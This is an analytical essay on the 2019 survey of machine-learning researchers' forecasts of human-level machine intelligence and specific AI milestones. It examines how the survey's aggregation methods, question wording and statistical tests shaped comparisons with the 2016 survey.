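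Grace and colleagues had used the mean probabilities method to combine the 2016 curves. For each future year, they read each person's probability off their curve and averaged the results. Plotting these averages gives the group curve, which is not necessarily a gamma curve.

For 2019, the team switched to the median parameters method. They took the median shape and, separately, the median scale of 289 people's gamma curves, then drew one gamma curve with those two values. The published result is a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107. A gamma curve with shape 2.5 and scale 19 years closely matches this result. Counting from 2019, it reaches the three probabilities after 15.3, 41.3 and 87.7 years, which gives the same dates after rounding. It also comes within a year of the published dates for 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 80%.

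As a check, the team also used locally estimated scatterplot smoothing (LOESS), which does not assume a particular shape for the curve. LOESS estimates the probability at each date from the answers near that date, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The team set the width of this range using a standard statistical criterion that balances a close fit against a simple curve.

With this questionnaire, a curve smoothed by LOESS can hardly rise above 90% for dates more than 50 years away, however sure respondents were. No one in the fixed-years framing gave a probability for dates that distant, so the only raw answers come from the fixed-probabilities framing. Those answers are all at 10%, 50% or 90%.

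All three methods give a 50% date close to 2060 for the 2019 survey. They differ more at the two ends, where the median parameters curve starts lower and finishes higher than the others. This makes it steeper, so its likely dates fall within a shorter period.

### Why the team changed method

The team had preregistered the mean probabilities method. Their main reasons for preferring the new method were its accuracy and resistance to outliers, though they also cited others, including simpler computation.

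The new method resists outliers better than the old one, but the old one was not very vulnerable to them because it averaged probabilities rather than years. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so one person among 289 can move the group's probability for any date by only about a third of a percentage point. Outliers can distort an average of years far more. When 27 members of the later panel said in 2016 how long it would take for HLMI to be 90% likely, their median answer was 97 years and their mean was more than 11,000.

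Averages of probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%. If the right answer is 97%, a person can be too low by a wide margin but too high by only three points, so the average of many imperfect estimates will probably be too low. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows mathematically that when each expert's uncertainty is about right, the average of their distributions is too wide, which makes the group look less sure than it should. But if the experts are overconfident, the extra width can help offset that, and nobody knows how overconfident AI researchers are about HLMI.

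To support the accuracy of their method, Zhang and colleagues cited two works by the forecasting researcher J. Tidwell, one of them with co-authors. The earlier is a dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief* (2017), which compared ways of turning a few judgements about the timing of events into curves. Its abstract supports the team's use of least squares, which gave the most accurate forecasts for individuals. But it also reports that exponential curves, which are gamma curves with the shape fixed at 1, predicted better than gamma curves with a free shape. The free-shape curves matched people's answers more closely, but apparently matched noise as well.

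The dissertation's best-performing method for groups was a mixture of individual distributions, fitted with a Bayesian model. This is arguably closer to the mean probabilities method, which also mixes individual distributions, than to taking medians of parameters, so the dissertation alone is weak support for the switch. Tidwell also warned that when an event happens long after the last date people were asked about, the forecast depends heavily on the model, and readers should be cautious about treating it as the crowd's belief. For respondents in the fixed-years framing, this warning applies to everything after 2069.

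### The trouble with separate medians

A person's shape and scale are linked, because a fit with a larger shape generally needs a smaller scale to reach the same date. The median parameters method takes the median of each separately. An example with three invented respondents shows the effect this can have.

| | Shape | Scale (years) | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 1 | 100 | 69 |
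| Second respondent | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| Third respondent | 5 | 20 | 93 |
| Combined curve | 3 | 20 | 53 |

The combined curve has the second respondent's shape and the third respondent's scale, and its 50% date is 16 years earlier than the median of the three respondents' 50% dates. That gap alone doesn't rule out the method, since averaging the respondents' probabilities gives about 56 years for the same people.

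The answer also depends on how the analyst describes the curves, which is harder to defend. A gamma curve can be specified by its shape and average wait just as well as by its shape and scale. The average waits here are 100, 30 and 100 years, so the medians would be a shape of 3 and a wait of 100 years, and the combined curve would cross 50% after about 89 years. The group forecast moves by 36 years even though the respondents' beliefs are the same in both calculations.

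In an extreme case from the survey, two panel members forecast when AI would be able to sort images of unfamiliar objects into the right classes. One gave a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 20. The other gave 10% within one year, 20% within five and 25% within ten. Gamma curves fitted to these answers have shapes of roughly 3.7 and 0.4, with scales of roughly 3 and 450 years, and they cross 50% after about 10 and 60 years. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so the combined curve had a scale of more than 200 years and a shape of about 2, much larger than the shape fitted with the 450-year scale. As a result, it reached 50% in 2404, more than three centuries after either person's date. The mean probabilities method gave 2033.

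Two odd curves can't distort a forecast combined from 289 people in this way, and the agreement between methods on the 2060 date suggests that nothing similar happened there. The results for very small groups are much more suspect.

*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes instead taking the median of everyone's probability at each date. Each probability then comes from a curve that somebody's answers produced, and the way the analyst describes the curves doesn't affect the result. In the invented example, the 50% date would be 69 years away, the middle of the three. The paper shows that this median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are well calibrated and independent of one another, a strong assumption for people who read the same papers and go to the same conferences. Adamczewski used it for the 2023 data because it gives the same curve whether one takes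 the median of probabilities or of years, but he described his confidence that it improved on the mean as "very low".

### "Never", and the steeper curve

Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so none can represent the belief that HLMI might never exist. If someone sees a 30% chance that it never will, the fitting process has to spread that 30% over later dates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and thought it partly explained why their group curve was so steep. They advised readers to keep it in mind when interpreting dates far in the future.

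It can't explain why the median parameters curve is steeper than the mean probabilities curve, though, because both start from the same individual gamma curves, all of which end at 100%. The more likely reason is disagreement between respondents. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the effect with two bell curves, one centred on 1 and the other on 3. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two humps, while averaging their quantiles (the values at which each curve reaches a given probability) gives a single hump in between.

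Like averaging quantiles, the median parameters method replaces a divided group with one typical forecaster. If half the field expected HLMI around 2035 and the other half around 2100, the mean probabilities curve would rise, flatten out and rise again, which a single gamma curve can't do. The gamma curve's spread roughly measures how unsure a typical respondent was and leaves out much of the disagreement among respondents.

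Among other surveys, *Forecasting Transformative AI* also fitted gamma curves by least squares and reported a median aggregate, while AI Impacts continued to average probabilities in 2023.

### What the confidence intervals measure

The team used bootstrapping to put a 95% confidence interval around the group curve. Bootstrapping estimates how much a result depends on who happened to be in the sample. A computer draws 289 people at random from the 289 respondents, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each person's three answers stay together. The computer then calculates a new group curve from the people drawn. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

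The interval shows how far the curve might have moved with a different set of similar respondents. It does not account for a biased response or a poor choice of method, and it doesn't mean that HLMI has a 95% chance of arriving between two dates. It also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Adamczewski noted that a band containing 95% of the individual curves from 2023 would cover almost the whole chart. When the questions about tasks and occupations were pooled, even the middle half of those respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

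### The 2016 forecast, recalculated

Grace and colleagues originally reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years of the 2016 survey, or by 2061. When the 2019 team applied the median parameters method to the same answers, they got 2058. Grace and colleagues also gave 2057 when comparing their results with Toby Walsh's 2017 survey. They didn't explain the difference, but 2057 may be the median of individual dates, which would have been the natural figure to compare with Walsh's medians.

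Three years is a small change over such a long period, but the early part of the curve changed far more. The original method gave a 10% chance by 2025, whereas the recalculated curve gives only 2% by then and doesn't reach 10% until 2032. The two curves therefore give quite different impressions of whether researchers in 2016 took very early arrival seriously.

The choice of method affects whether the forecast moved earlier or later between the surveys. The 2019 forecast of 2060 is one year earlier than the original 2061, but two years later than the recalculated 2058, which is the fairer comparison.

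## When did researchers expect HLMI, and had that changed since 2016?

The 2060 date is the midpoint of a wide forecast. In the results that Zhang and colleagues published, the 289 newly contacted authors as a group gave these chances that human-level machine intelligence would exist by each year:

| Year | Chance by then |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% |
| 2030 | 5% |
| 2040 | 18% |
| 2050 | 34% |
| 2060 | 50% |
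| 2070 | 63% |
| 2080 | 73% |

In the forecast, HLMI was most likely to arrive in the 2040s, with a 16% chance, and the cumulative probability rose fastest late in that decade. The median year was later because the forecast had a long tail, with a 27% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2080. The chance that HLMI would exist reached 25% in about 2044 and 75% in about 2082.

The 2060 date was late compared with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, although their definition was easier to meet. Among all the surveys that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, most group forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but those made since 2016 mostly fell between 2040 and 2070, a range that includes 2060.

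### Who expected it sooner

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took it in North America. Zhang and colleagues estimated the difference with the same kind of regression that they used for question framing. Their model of demographic characteristics gave these results:

| Comparison | Coefficient | Standard error | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
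| First degree in Asia rather than North America | −0.472 | 0.229 | 38% fewer |
| First degree in Europe rather than North America | −0.207 | 0.273 | 19% fewer |
| Women and others rather than men | −0.369 | 0.270 | 31% fewer |

Only the coefficient for Asian degrees is statistically significant at the 5% level. It implies that if a researcher with a North American degree said 67 years, an otherwise similar researcher with an Asian degree would say about 42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 60% fewer years.

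The fullest model gives nearly the same result, with a coefficient of −0.495, or 39% fewer years. The paper reports 49%, probably from misreading that coefficient. It also says question framing was the only significant predictor in that model, but its table marks the Asian coefficient as significant too.

The regional difference would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of predictors tested. That matters less than usual, because the team had good reason to look for it. In 2016, Grace and colleagues had found a larger gap, with a coefficient of 1.05 for North American degrees relative to Asian ones (p below 0.00001), which means that North Americans' forecasts were almost three times as long. In the two largest national groups, the forecasts were 28 years for people with Chinese first degrees and 76 years for those with American ones. The 2023 survey found a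 smaller gap in the same direction, with respondents with Asian first degrees expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

Nobody has explained the difference. General optimism about AI does not explain it well, because in 2016 Asian and North American respondents disagreed far less about most particular jobs than about HLMI. They expected truck driving to be automated in 10.2 and 10.6 years respectively, and the job of AI researcher in 109 and 124 years. Europeans were more optimistic than either group about the automation of AI researchers, at 80 years. Asian and North American respondents may have understood the HLMI question differently, or had different ways of answering questions about the distant future.

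The location of a first degree is also only a rough guide to nationality, and Zhang and colleagues warn that using it this way can misclassify up to 20% of people. Such errors would normally make a real difference between nationalities look smaller than it is.

Little else predicted the dates. Respondents' views on whether HLMI would be good for humanity made no clear difference. People who knew more about AI safety gave slightly later dates, if anything, but the difference could easily be chance. The only other result significant at the 5% level was that people with no recorded answer about their familiarity with AI safety gave forecasts about 41% shorter. That result is hard to explain, and it shows why the team was cautious about isolated findings.

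Most of the disagreement among researchers is therefore unexplained, and many of them may not have realised how much they disagreed. In 2016, AI Impacts found that forecasts varied widely, yet more than half of respondents guessed that their views on when HLMI would exist differed "not much" from those of the typical AI researcher.

### The same question to different people

Zhang and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2016 forecasts by applying the median parameters method to both sets of answers. They did the same for the panel of 49 people who had answered in both years.

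| Chance of HLMI | All 2016 respondents | New authors, 2019 | Panel in 2016 | Panel in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 30% | 2045 | 2047 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 50% | 2058 | 2060 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 70% | 2074 | 2076 | 2077 | 2097 |
| 90% | 2106 | 2107 | 2105 | 2134 |

The forecast dates for HLMI were only a year or two later in the 2019 conference sample than in the 2016 one. Because more than three years had passed between the surveys, the expected wait had become slightly shorter. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 42 years away in 2016 and 41 years away in 2019.

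The team used randomization inference to check whether the difference could be due to chance. If nothing had changed between the surveys, the labels "2016" and "2019" would be arbitrary. The method shuffles these labels among the forecasts many times, each time drawing a new curve for each group and measuring how far apart the two curves are. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

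For the shuffling, the team measured the distance between two curves in two ways. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between them, which makes it better at detecting a large but brief disagreement. Here the gap was about four percentage points, in the late 2040s. The Wasserstein metric is the whole area between the curves, which makes it better at detecting a small disagreement that lasts for decades. That area is a probability multiplied by a length of time, so it is measured in years, and here it was 1.8.

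Neither result was close to significant. About 65% of shuffles produced a vertical gap as large as the real one, and 60% produced an area as large as the real one. When the team added the panel's 2019 answers to those of the new authors, the difference from 2016 grew, but the p-values were still about 0.3.

However, these tests would probably have missed a real shift of four or five years in either direction, even with hundreds of people in each survey. If the shuffled differences roughly follow a bell curve, the published figures imply that the forecast would have had to move by about eight years for the change to be statistically significant.

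The mix of respondents may also have changed. Of the 2016 respondents whose region was known, about a third had first degrees from Asia, compared with 39% in 2019. Those researchers tend to expect HLMI sooner, so a larger share of them could have made the 2019 survey's forecast a year or two earlier. But the share may not have grown, because the 2016 team counted the Middle East separately and the 2019 team may have included it in Asia.

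### The same question to the same people

Comparing the panel's answers avoids the changes in respondents and definition, and each member saw the same framing both times. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076.

About three of those 14 years come from the time that passed between the surveys. If someone answered "40 years" in both 2016 and 2019, their predicted date would be more than three years later the second time. The other 11 years are an increase in the expected wait.

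The largest vertical gap between the panel's two curves was 19 percentage points (p = 0.11), and the area between them was 6.5 years (p = 0.10). A one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave p = 0.06. The team also compared each person's two curves and found no significant average change.

All the randomization tests of HLMI forecasts stopped at 2080, which made little difference for the conference samples but left out much of the panel's movement. The panel's two curves were still 18 percentage points apart in 2080. The average delay across the nine probabilities that the team published, from 10% to 90%, is about 15 years, and the area between the curves over the whole future would be about the same. More than half of the change therefore lies after 2080. Including later dates would not necessarily have made the result significant, because shuffled curves would also differ more in the distant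 future.

Splitting the panel by framing makes the result harder to interpret.

| Question | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-probabilities framing (27 people)** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| **Fixed-years framing (22 people)** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
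| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues tested each group's raw answers with a signed-rank test, which ranks the changes between the two surveys by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. They used a version that accounts for the correlation between each person's three answers.

The 27 people who named years showed no consistent change (p = 0.86). Their median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by seven years, but their median waits for 10% and 90% chances each rose by three. In calendar terms, the 50% date moved from about 2063 to 2059, while the 10% and 90% dates each moved about six years later. The mean wait for a 50% chance fell much further, from 453 years to 125, but a few extreme answers almost certainly account for the size of that drop.

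The 22 people who gave probabilities became more doubtful (p = 0.03). Their median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. If their beliefs about dates had stayed the same, it should have risen slightly, to perhaps 24%, because the 40 years now ended in 2059 instead of 2056. The mean also fell, from 42% to 25%, so the drop was not limited to the median.

These 22 people probably account for most of the panel's 14-year delay, and the curve-fitting magnified their change of mind. Their typical answers were so far below 50% that any 50% date had to come from extending a curve well past the last date in the question. A gamma curve fitted to their median answers reaches 50% after roughly 90 years using the 2016 data and roughly 160 years using the 2019 data. Neither curve necessarily matches any respondent's view, but the example shows how a drop of 12 percentage points in the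 probability of HLMI within 40 years can delay the 50% date by about 70 years.

The p-value of 0.03 (0.0257 before rounding) narrowly misses significance under Holm's correction for testing two groups, which requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.025. Even without that correction, a significant result in only one group wouldn't show that the groups differed. With just 22 and 27 people in the groups, chance alone could explain why one group's forecasts changed and the other's didn't.

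### Were researchers' beliefs stable?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the results illustrate "stability in how AI/ML experts think about the probability of HLMI". Their abstract is more careful about the panel, attributing the lack of a significant change there to the small sample. But if the panel was too small to detect a real change, the lack of a significant change is not evidence of stability.

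AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) raises a more basic objection. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own 2016 and 2022 surveys, because the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. Other things being equal, the easier 2019 definition should have produced an earlier date, but it did not.

There are several ways to explain this, and they differ in what they predict for the panel, whose definition never changed.

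| What happened between 2016 and 2019 | New authors' date compared with 2016 | Panel's date compared with 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs stayed the same and researchers ignored the new definition | Same | Same |
| Beliefs stayed the same and researchers took the easier definition into account | Earlier | Same |
| Researchers came to expect HLMI later and took the easier definition into account | Could be the same, if the effects cancel | Later |
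| Researchers came to expect HLMI later and ignored the new definition | Later | Later |
| **Survey result** | **2 years later** | **14 years later** |

Taken at face value, the results best fit the explanation that researchers had come to expect HLMI later, but the easier definition hid this change. The panel's date moved 14 years later and the conference samples' moved two, so the easier definition would have made the forecast about 12 years earlier. That figure treats two uncertain estimates as exact and assumes that the new authors' views had changed in the same way as the panel's.

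The stable-beliefs explanation is also more plausible than the table suggests. The easier threshold should have led the new authors to give earlier dates, but the question they were asked also lacked two instructions that would probably have made their dates earlier. These differences could have offset each other, leaving the date unchanged even if beliefs had stayed the same and researchers had read the definition carefully.

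The 2016 survey gives reason to doubt that respondents read the HLMI question carefully. According to AI Impacts, respondents who considered a series of occupations before forecasting the automation of all of them gave a median chance of 0.01% within 20 years, while those who considered HLMI directly gave 10%, though the two questions should have had similar answers. People asked about HLMI also expected it earlier than others expected the automation of AI research, which is one of the tasks HLMI would have to do.

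Wording, or something that came with it, had a very large effect here, but in a direction that the definitions can't justify. After the gap appeared again in 2023, Grace and colleagues suggested several possible causes. Thinking about specific jobs may have changed researchers' expectations, or they may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only what was feasible. If researchers respond more to associations like these than to the literal threshold, nobody can predict whether asking about "more than 90% of tasks" instead of "every task" would bring their forecasts forward.

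The best evidence that the forecast was stable comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which returned to the 2016 definition and again questioned NeurIPS and ICML authors. Under the original method of combining forecasts, the 50% date was 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The forecast could have moved later by 2019 and back again by 2022, but there is no particular reason to think so.

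Individual researchers may still have changed their forecasts. The people who publish at a conference change over three years, and the field was growing. Established researchers could have moved to later dates while newcomers expected HLMI sooner, leaving the average unchanged. In that case, the panel's later date and the unchanged date for the conference samples would both be right. Zhang and colleagues could have examined this by comparing newcomers with experienced researchers under the same definition, but they gave the two groups in their survey different definitions.

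Forty-nine people are too few to distinguish between these accounts. By the same rough calculation as for the conference samples, the panel's 50% date would have had to move by about 17 years for the result to be significant, and a real shift would have had to be about 24 years to have an 80% chance of being detected. The result is therefore evidence against a very large shift in either direction, but it can't show that forecasts were stable, because a real delay of ten years would usually not have produced a significant result. An 80% chance of detecting a 14-year shift would have required about 140 people, almost three times as many as the team had.

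Zhang and colleagues recommended following more people for longer, partly to find out whether the panel's delay was real. AI Impacts did some of this in 2022, when it contacted everyone who had completed either earlier survey and asked them again the questions they had answered before.

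## What did they forecast for specific milestones?

The 2019 forecast for HLMI was almost the same as in 2016, but some forecasts for narrower achievements changed a great deal. For example, the 2016 respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while the new authors surveyed in 2019 put that date at 2034. Zhang and colleagues reported that forecasts had moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys, and took this as a sign of more optimism about AI progress. There is good evidence of a real change for about five of the 18. For many of the others, the direction of the change depends on how the analyst combines the answers and which form of the question people received.

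### The milestones and their dates

The team asked each new author about only three milestones, so the number of forecasts per milestone ranged from 25 for composing a hit song to 45 for the Putnam Competition, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. Because the team also split respondents between the two framings, some results for a single framing come from just 11 people.

The 18 shared milestones came from the 32 in the 2016 survey. The team added others after consulting AI researchers, looking for achievements that were easy to understand and had clear criteria for success. The paper's text mentions four new milestones:

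- finding a serious vulnerability in widely used software
- beating the best human team in the final of a leading hacking contest
- driving better than the median human
- assembling an IKEA chair faster than the median human

The questionnaire and the tables of combined forecasts include a fifth milestone, completing open-world video games faster than people can. The forecasts gave each of the five a 50% chance of being reached by a date between late 2024 and late 2028.

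The table below shows 12 of the 18 shared milestones, with each year's answers combined by the median parameters method. Changes are calculated before rounding.

| Milestone | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2019 survey | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam Competition | 2060 | 2031 | −29.3 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2059 | 2034 | −24.7 |
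| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2056 | 2044 | −11.9 |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2034 | 2024 | −9.4 |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2035 | 2025 | −9.4 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2039 | 2031 | −7.7 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2035 | 2028 | −6.9 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2031 | 2028 | −3.1 |
| Read text aloud as well as a voice actor | 2026 | 2025 | −1.0 |
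| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 2024 | 2026 | +2.1 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2021 | 2023 | +2.2 |
| Handle phone banking as well as human operators | 2022 | 2026 | +3.5 |

### "Feasible" and "achieved"

In 2016 the team asked when each milestone would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In 2019 the team instead asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", so that it would be easier to tell later whether a forecast had come true.

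The new wording is harder to satisfy because a milestone must be feasible before anyone can achieve it, and a laboratory may never attempt a feasible one. A respondent whose beliefs hadn't changed should therefore have given a later date in 2019. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an earlier date must reflect a change in beliefs, while a later date could just reflect the time between a milestone becoming feasible and somebody achieving it.

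This is a good argument that researchers had become more optimistic, and accounting for the time between the surveys strengthens it. The 2016 curve for Angry Birds put the chance that AI would be able to beat the best players before the 2019 survey at roughly one in three. Someone who accepted that curve and then saw that AI still couldn't beat them should have moved their 50% date from 2021 to about 2022, without becoming more pessimistic about AI. The 50% date in the 2019 survey was only slightly later than that.

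The team also reworded some of the milestones. In 2016 a short story counted towards the bestseller milestone, and it only had to be "good enough" to make the list. In 2019 it had to be a novel that actually made the list. The history essay changed from high-school work to a ten-page college essay. Both changes made the milestones harder. The LEGO milestone became easier, because the 2016 version required "non-specialized" robotics hardware and the 2019 version allowed "specialized" hardware. An earlier forecast for LEGO doesn't necessarily mean that respondents had become more optimistic.

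### Thirteen of 18, or seven?

When the team combined the same answers with the mean probabilities method, only seven of the 18 milestones moved earlier. Six switched from earlier to later: assembling LEGO, composing a hit song, writing Python, transcribing speech, explaining moves in computer games, and recognising an object after seeing one picture of it. Some of these changes were tiny, such as the forecast for the hit song, which moved later by about a month.

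The forecast date for AI writing a bestseller still moved earlier, but by 15 years instead of 25. Under the mean probabilities method, the 2016 survey's date is 2049, as Grace and colleagues originally published.

The two methods give 50% dates that are always within four years of each other for the 2019 survey, but differ by up to 11 years for the 2016 survey. AI Impacts published the raw answers from 2016, which help show which method describes them better. This table gives all waits in years from the 2016 survey.

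| Milestone | Median wait for a 50% chance, raw answers | Median chance within 10 years, raw answers | Wait for a 50% chance, median parameters | Wait for a 50% chance, mean probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 10 | 50% | 17 | 9 |
| LEGO | 10 | 57.5% | 19 | 8 |
| Python code | 10 | 50% | 15 | 8 |
| Sorting unfamiliar images | 4.5 | 50% | 18 | 7 |

For Atari, the typical respondent in both framings gave a 50% chance within ten years, by 2026. The median parameters method gives a 50% date of late 2033, probably because it takes the medians of shape and scale separately, which can combine a shape typical of one framing with a scale typical of the other. The method makes the dates forecast in 2016 for these four milestones too late, which exaggerates how far the forecasts had moved by 2019.

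The error can also go the other way. For publishable theorems, the median wait for a 50% chance was 50 years, and the median chance within 50 years was 40%. Both answers imply a 50% date of 2066 or later, but the median parameters method gives 2056. The 2019 drop for theorems was therefore probably larger than the published 12 years.

### Ten years as the first date or the last

Under the median parameters method, the five milestones that respondents in 2016 had expected first moved later, and all the others moved earlier. As a result, the years by which the milestones were forecast to have a 50% chance of being reached ranged from 2023 to 2044, instead of from 2021 to 2060.

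A change in the questionnaire could have caused some of this. In 2016, people in the fixed-years framing gave the chance of each milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2019 the team asked about 1, 5 and 10 years instead, so ten years went from the nearest date to the furthest. If people tend to start with a low probability and end with a high one, they will give a higher probability for ten years when it comes last.

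The fixed-probabilities framing can serve as a check because it used 10%, 50% and 90% both times. The team assigned the framings at random, so a real change in beliefs should appear in both framings, but the median raw answers often moved in opposite directions.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance, 2016 | Years until a 50% chance, 2019 | Chance within 10 years, 2016 | Chance within 10 years, 2019 |
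|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone banking | 6 | 8 | 40% | 90% |
| Folding laundry | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 80% |
| History essay | 7 | 10 | 25% | 85% |
| Recognising an object from one picture | 8 | 10 | 25% | 60% |
| Python code | 10 | 10 | 50% | 70% |
| Bestseller | 30 | 15 | 1% | 20% |
| Putnam Competition | 35 | 12.5 | 5% | 50% |

People who named years expected the phone banking milestone to take longer than their counterparts had in 2016, while people who gave probabilities rated it much more likely than theirs had. Ten-year probabilities would be expected to rise somewhat, because the ten-year period in the 2019 survey ended more than three years later than the one in the 2016 survey. After interpolating between the 2016 answers to adjust for this, the median probability still rose for 17 of the 18 milestones. Among people who named years, the median date for a 50% chance moved earlier for only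 seven milestones.

Each median comes from a small group, and a few of the differences are probably due to chance, but a split of 17 to seven is hard to explain by chance. The new set of years almost certainly made some forecasts earlier. Zhang and colleagues seem to have recognised this problem elsewhere in their analysis, where they decided not to compare the panel's raw fixed-years answers about milestones because the years had changed. For the new authors, they relied on the fitted curves to put the answers on a common scale. Fitting a curve can adjust for people answering about different dates, but not for the dates' effect on their answers.

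### The forecasts that did change

Five milestones moved earlier under both methods and also in the raw answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. Among people asked to name years, these were the median waits for a 50% chance:

| Milestone | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 50 years | 20 years |
| Putnam Competition | 35 years | 12.5 years |
| Bestseller | 30 years | 15 years |
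| Atari games | 10 years | 4 years |
| Reading text aloud | 10 years | 3 years |

The groups had only 15 to 24 people each, but the first three changes are very large, and the switch from "feasible" to "achieved" should have made all five forecasts later. Researchers in 2019 therefore probably expected AI to succeed at mathematics and novel-writing much sooner than their predecessors had.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that the bestseller forecast might reflect advances in language processing based on transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the forecast for translation, another language task, moved later by about a year under either method, even though the milestone's wording had hardly changed. Perhaps researchers already expected good translation soon, so progress in 2018 and 2019 gave them less reason to change their minds.

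Even on these milestones, researchers disagreed widely. For the Putnam Competition, the middle half of the 2019 estimates for when AI would have a 50% chance of success ranged from 8.5 to 50 years. One person thought it would take 60,000 years for AI to have a 90% chance of producing publishable theorems.

### Tests that disagree

The team ran the same label-shuffling test on each milestone as it had on HLMI. Measured by the area between the curves (the Wasserstein metric), forecasts for three milestones differed significantly between the surveys: sorting unfamiliar images (p = 0.0002), Atari (p = 0.001) and Putnam (p = 0.01). The first two differences remain significant after Holm's correction for 18 tests. Those two milestones are also among the ones whose 2016 dates the median parameters method made too late.

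The paper reports that none of the three was significant by the largest gap (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic), but its table gives p = 0.010 for Putnam, which is significant at the 5% level before correction. The other two p-values are 0.20 and 0.08.

Zhang and colleagues also tested all 18 milestones together with nonparametric combination, which merges the separate p-values into one overall result. They tried three rules for merging them.

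| Measure of difference | Fisher's rule | Smallest p-value | Liptak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein metric | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.066 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The team called these results inconclusive. The pattern in the Wasserstein row fits a few large changes better than a general shift towards earlier dates, because the first two rules respond strongly to a few very small p-values, while Liptak's rule depends more on the whole set.

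Even the significant results don't prove that beliefs changed. Shuffling the labels is a fair test only if people with the same beliefs would have answered both surveys similarly. But half the respondents were asked about different years, and all of them were asked about milestones being "achieved" instead of "feasible", so differences in the questionnaire could have produced a low p-value.

### The panel

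The panel's milestone forecasts did not become significantly earlier overall. Forty-one people gave forecasts comparable with their 2016 answers. In a test of all the milestones together, neither the area between the curves (p = 0.68) nor the largest gap (p = 0.63) was significant. Eight of the 18 milestones moved earlier under the median parameters method, and six did under the mean probabilities method.

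In the fixed-probabilities framing, the panel's forecasts moved later (p = 0.04), based on 58 pairs of forecasts, each pair from one person about one milestone. This was the opposite of the main result for the new authors, although the harder "achieved" wording may explain it.

At most ten panel members forecast any one milestone, so their answers reveal little about particular milestones. Only one forecast when AI would write a bestseller, and that person's estimate of the time until a 50% chance rose from 50 years in 2016 to 70 in 2019. Another was the only panel member to give a number of years for the Putnam Competition, answering 200 in 2016 and five in 2019.

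### Milestones and HLMI

Someone who expects AI to write bestsellers and fold laundry soon might be expected to forecast an early date for HLMI too. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this among the new authors. They used 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people to test whether the time until a person's 50% date for HLMI predicted the time until their 50% date for a milestone. One version of the model gave each milestone its own baseline, so that it compared people who had forecast the same thing:

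log(wait for milestone) = baseline for that milestone + 0.067 × log(wait for HLMI)

A coefficient of 1 would mean that someone who expected HLMI to take twice as long also expected the milestone to take twice as long. The estimated coefficient was 0.067, which means they expected the milestone to take only about 5% longer. The standard error is 0.165 (p = 0.70), so the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% shorter to 31% longer. This rules out a close link between the two forecasts, but a modest one is still possible. A second version of the model gave almost the same result.

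The true link may also be stronger than the estimate. Many of the individual HLMI dates came from extending a curve far beyond the last date in the question, and random errors in a predictor generally move its coefficient towards zero. Framing could also have weakened the estimate. People given the fixed-years framing gave later dates for HLMI but often earlier ones for milestones, where the furthest date was only ten years away. If each person received the same framing for both questions, as in AI Impacts' surveys, this would have lowered the coefficient, because the model did not adjust for framing.

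If the link really is weak, one of the two main explanations is that researchers forecast milestones and HLMI separately. They may judge a milestone by what current systems can do and how quickly they are improving, but rely on a general impression for HLMI, without asking which steps would have to come first. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive. The large gap between forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations also suggests that many respondents had not worked out a consistent view.

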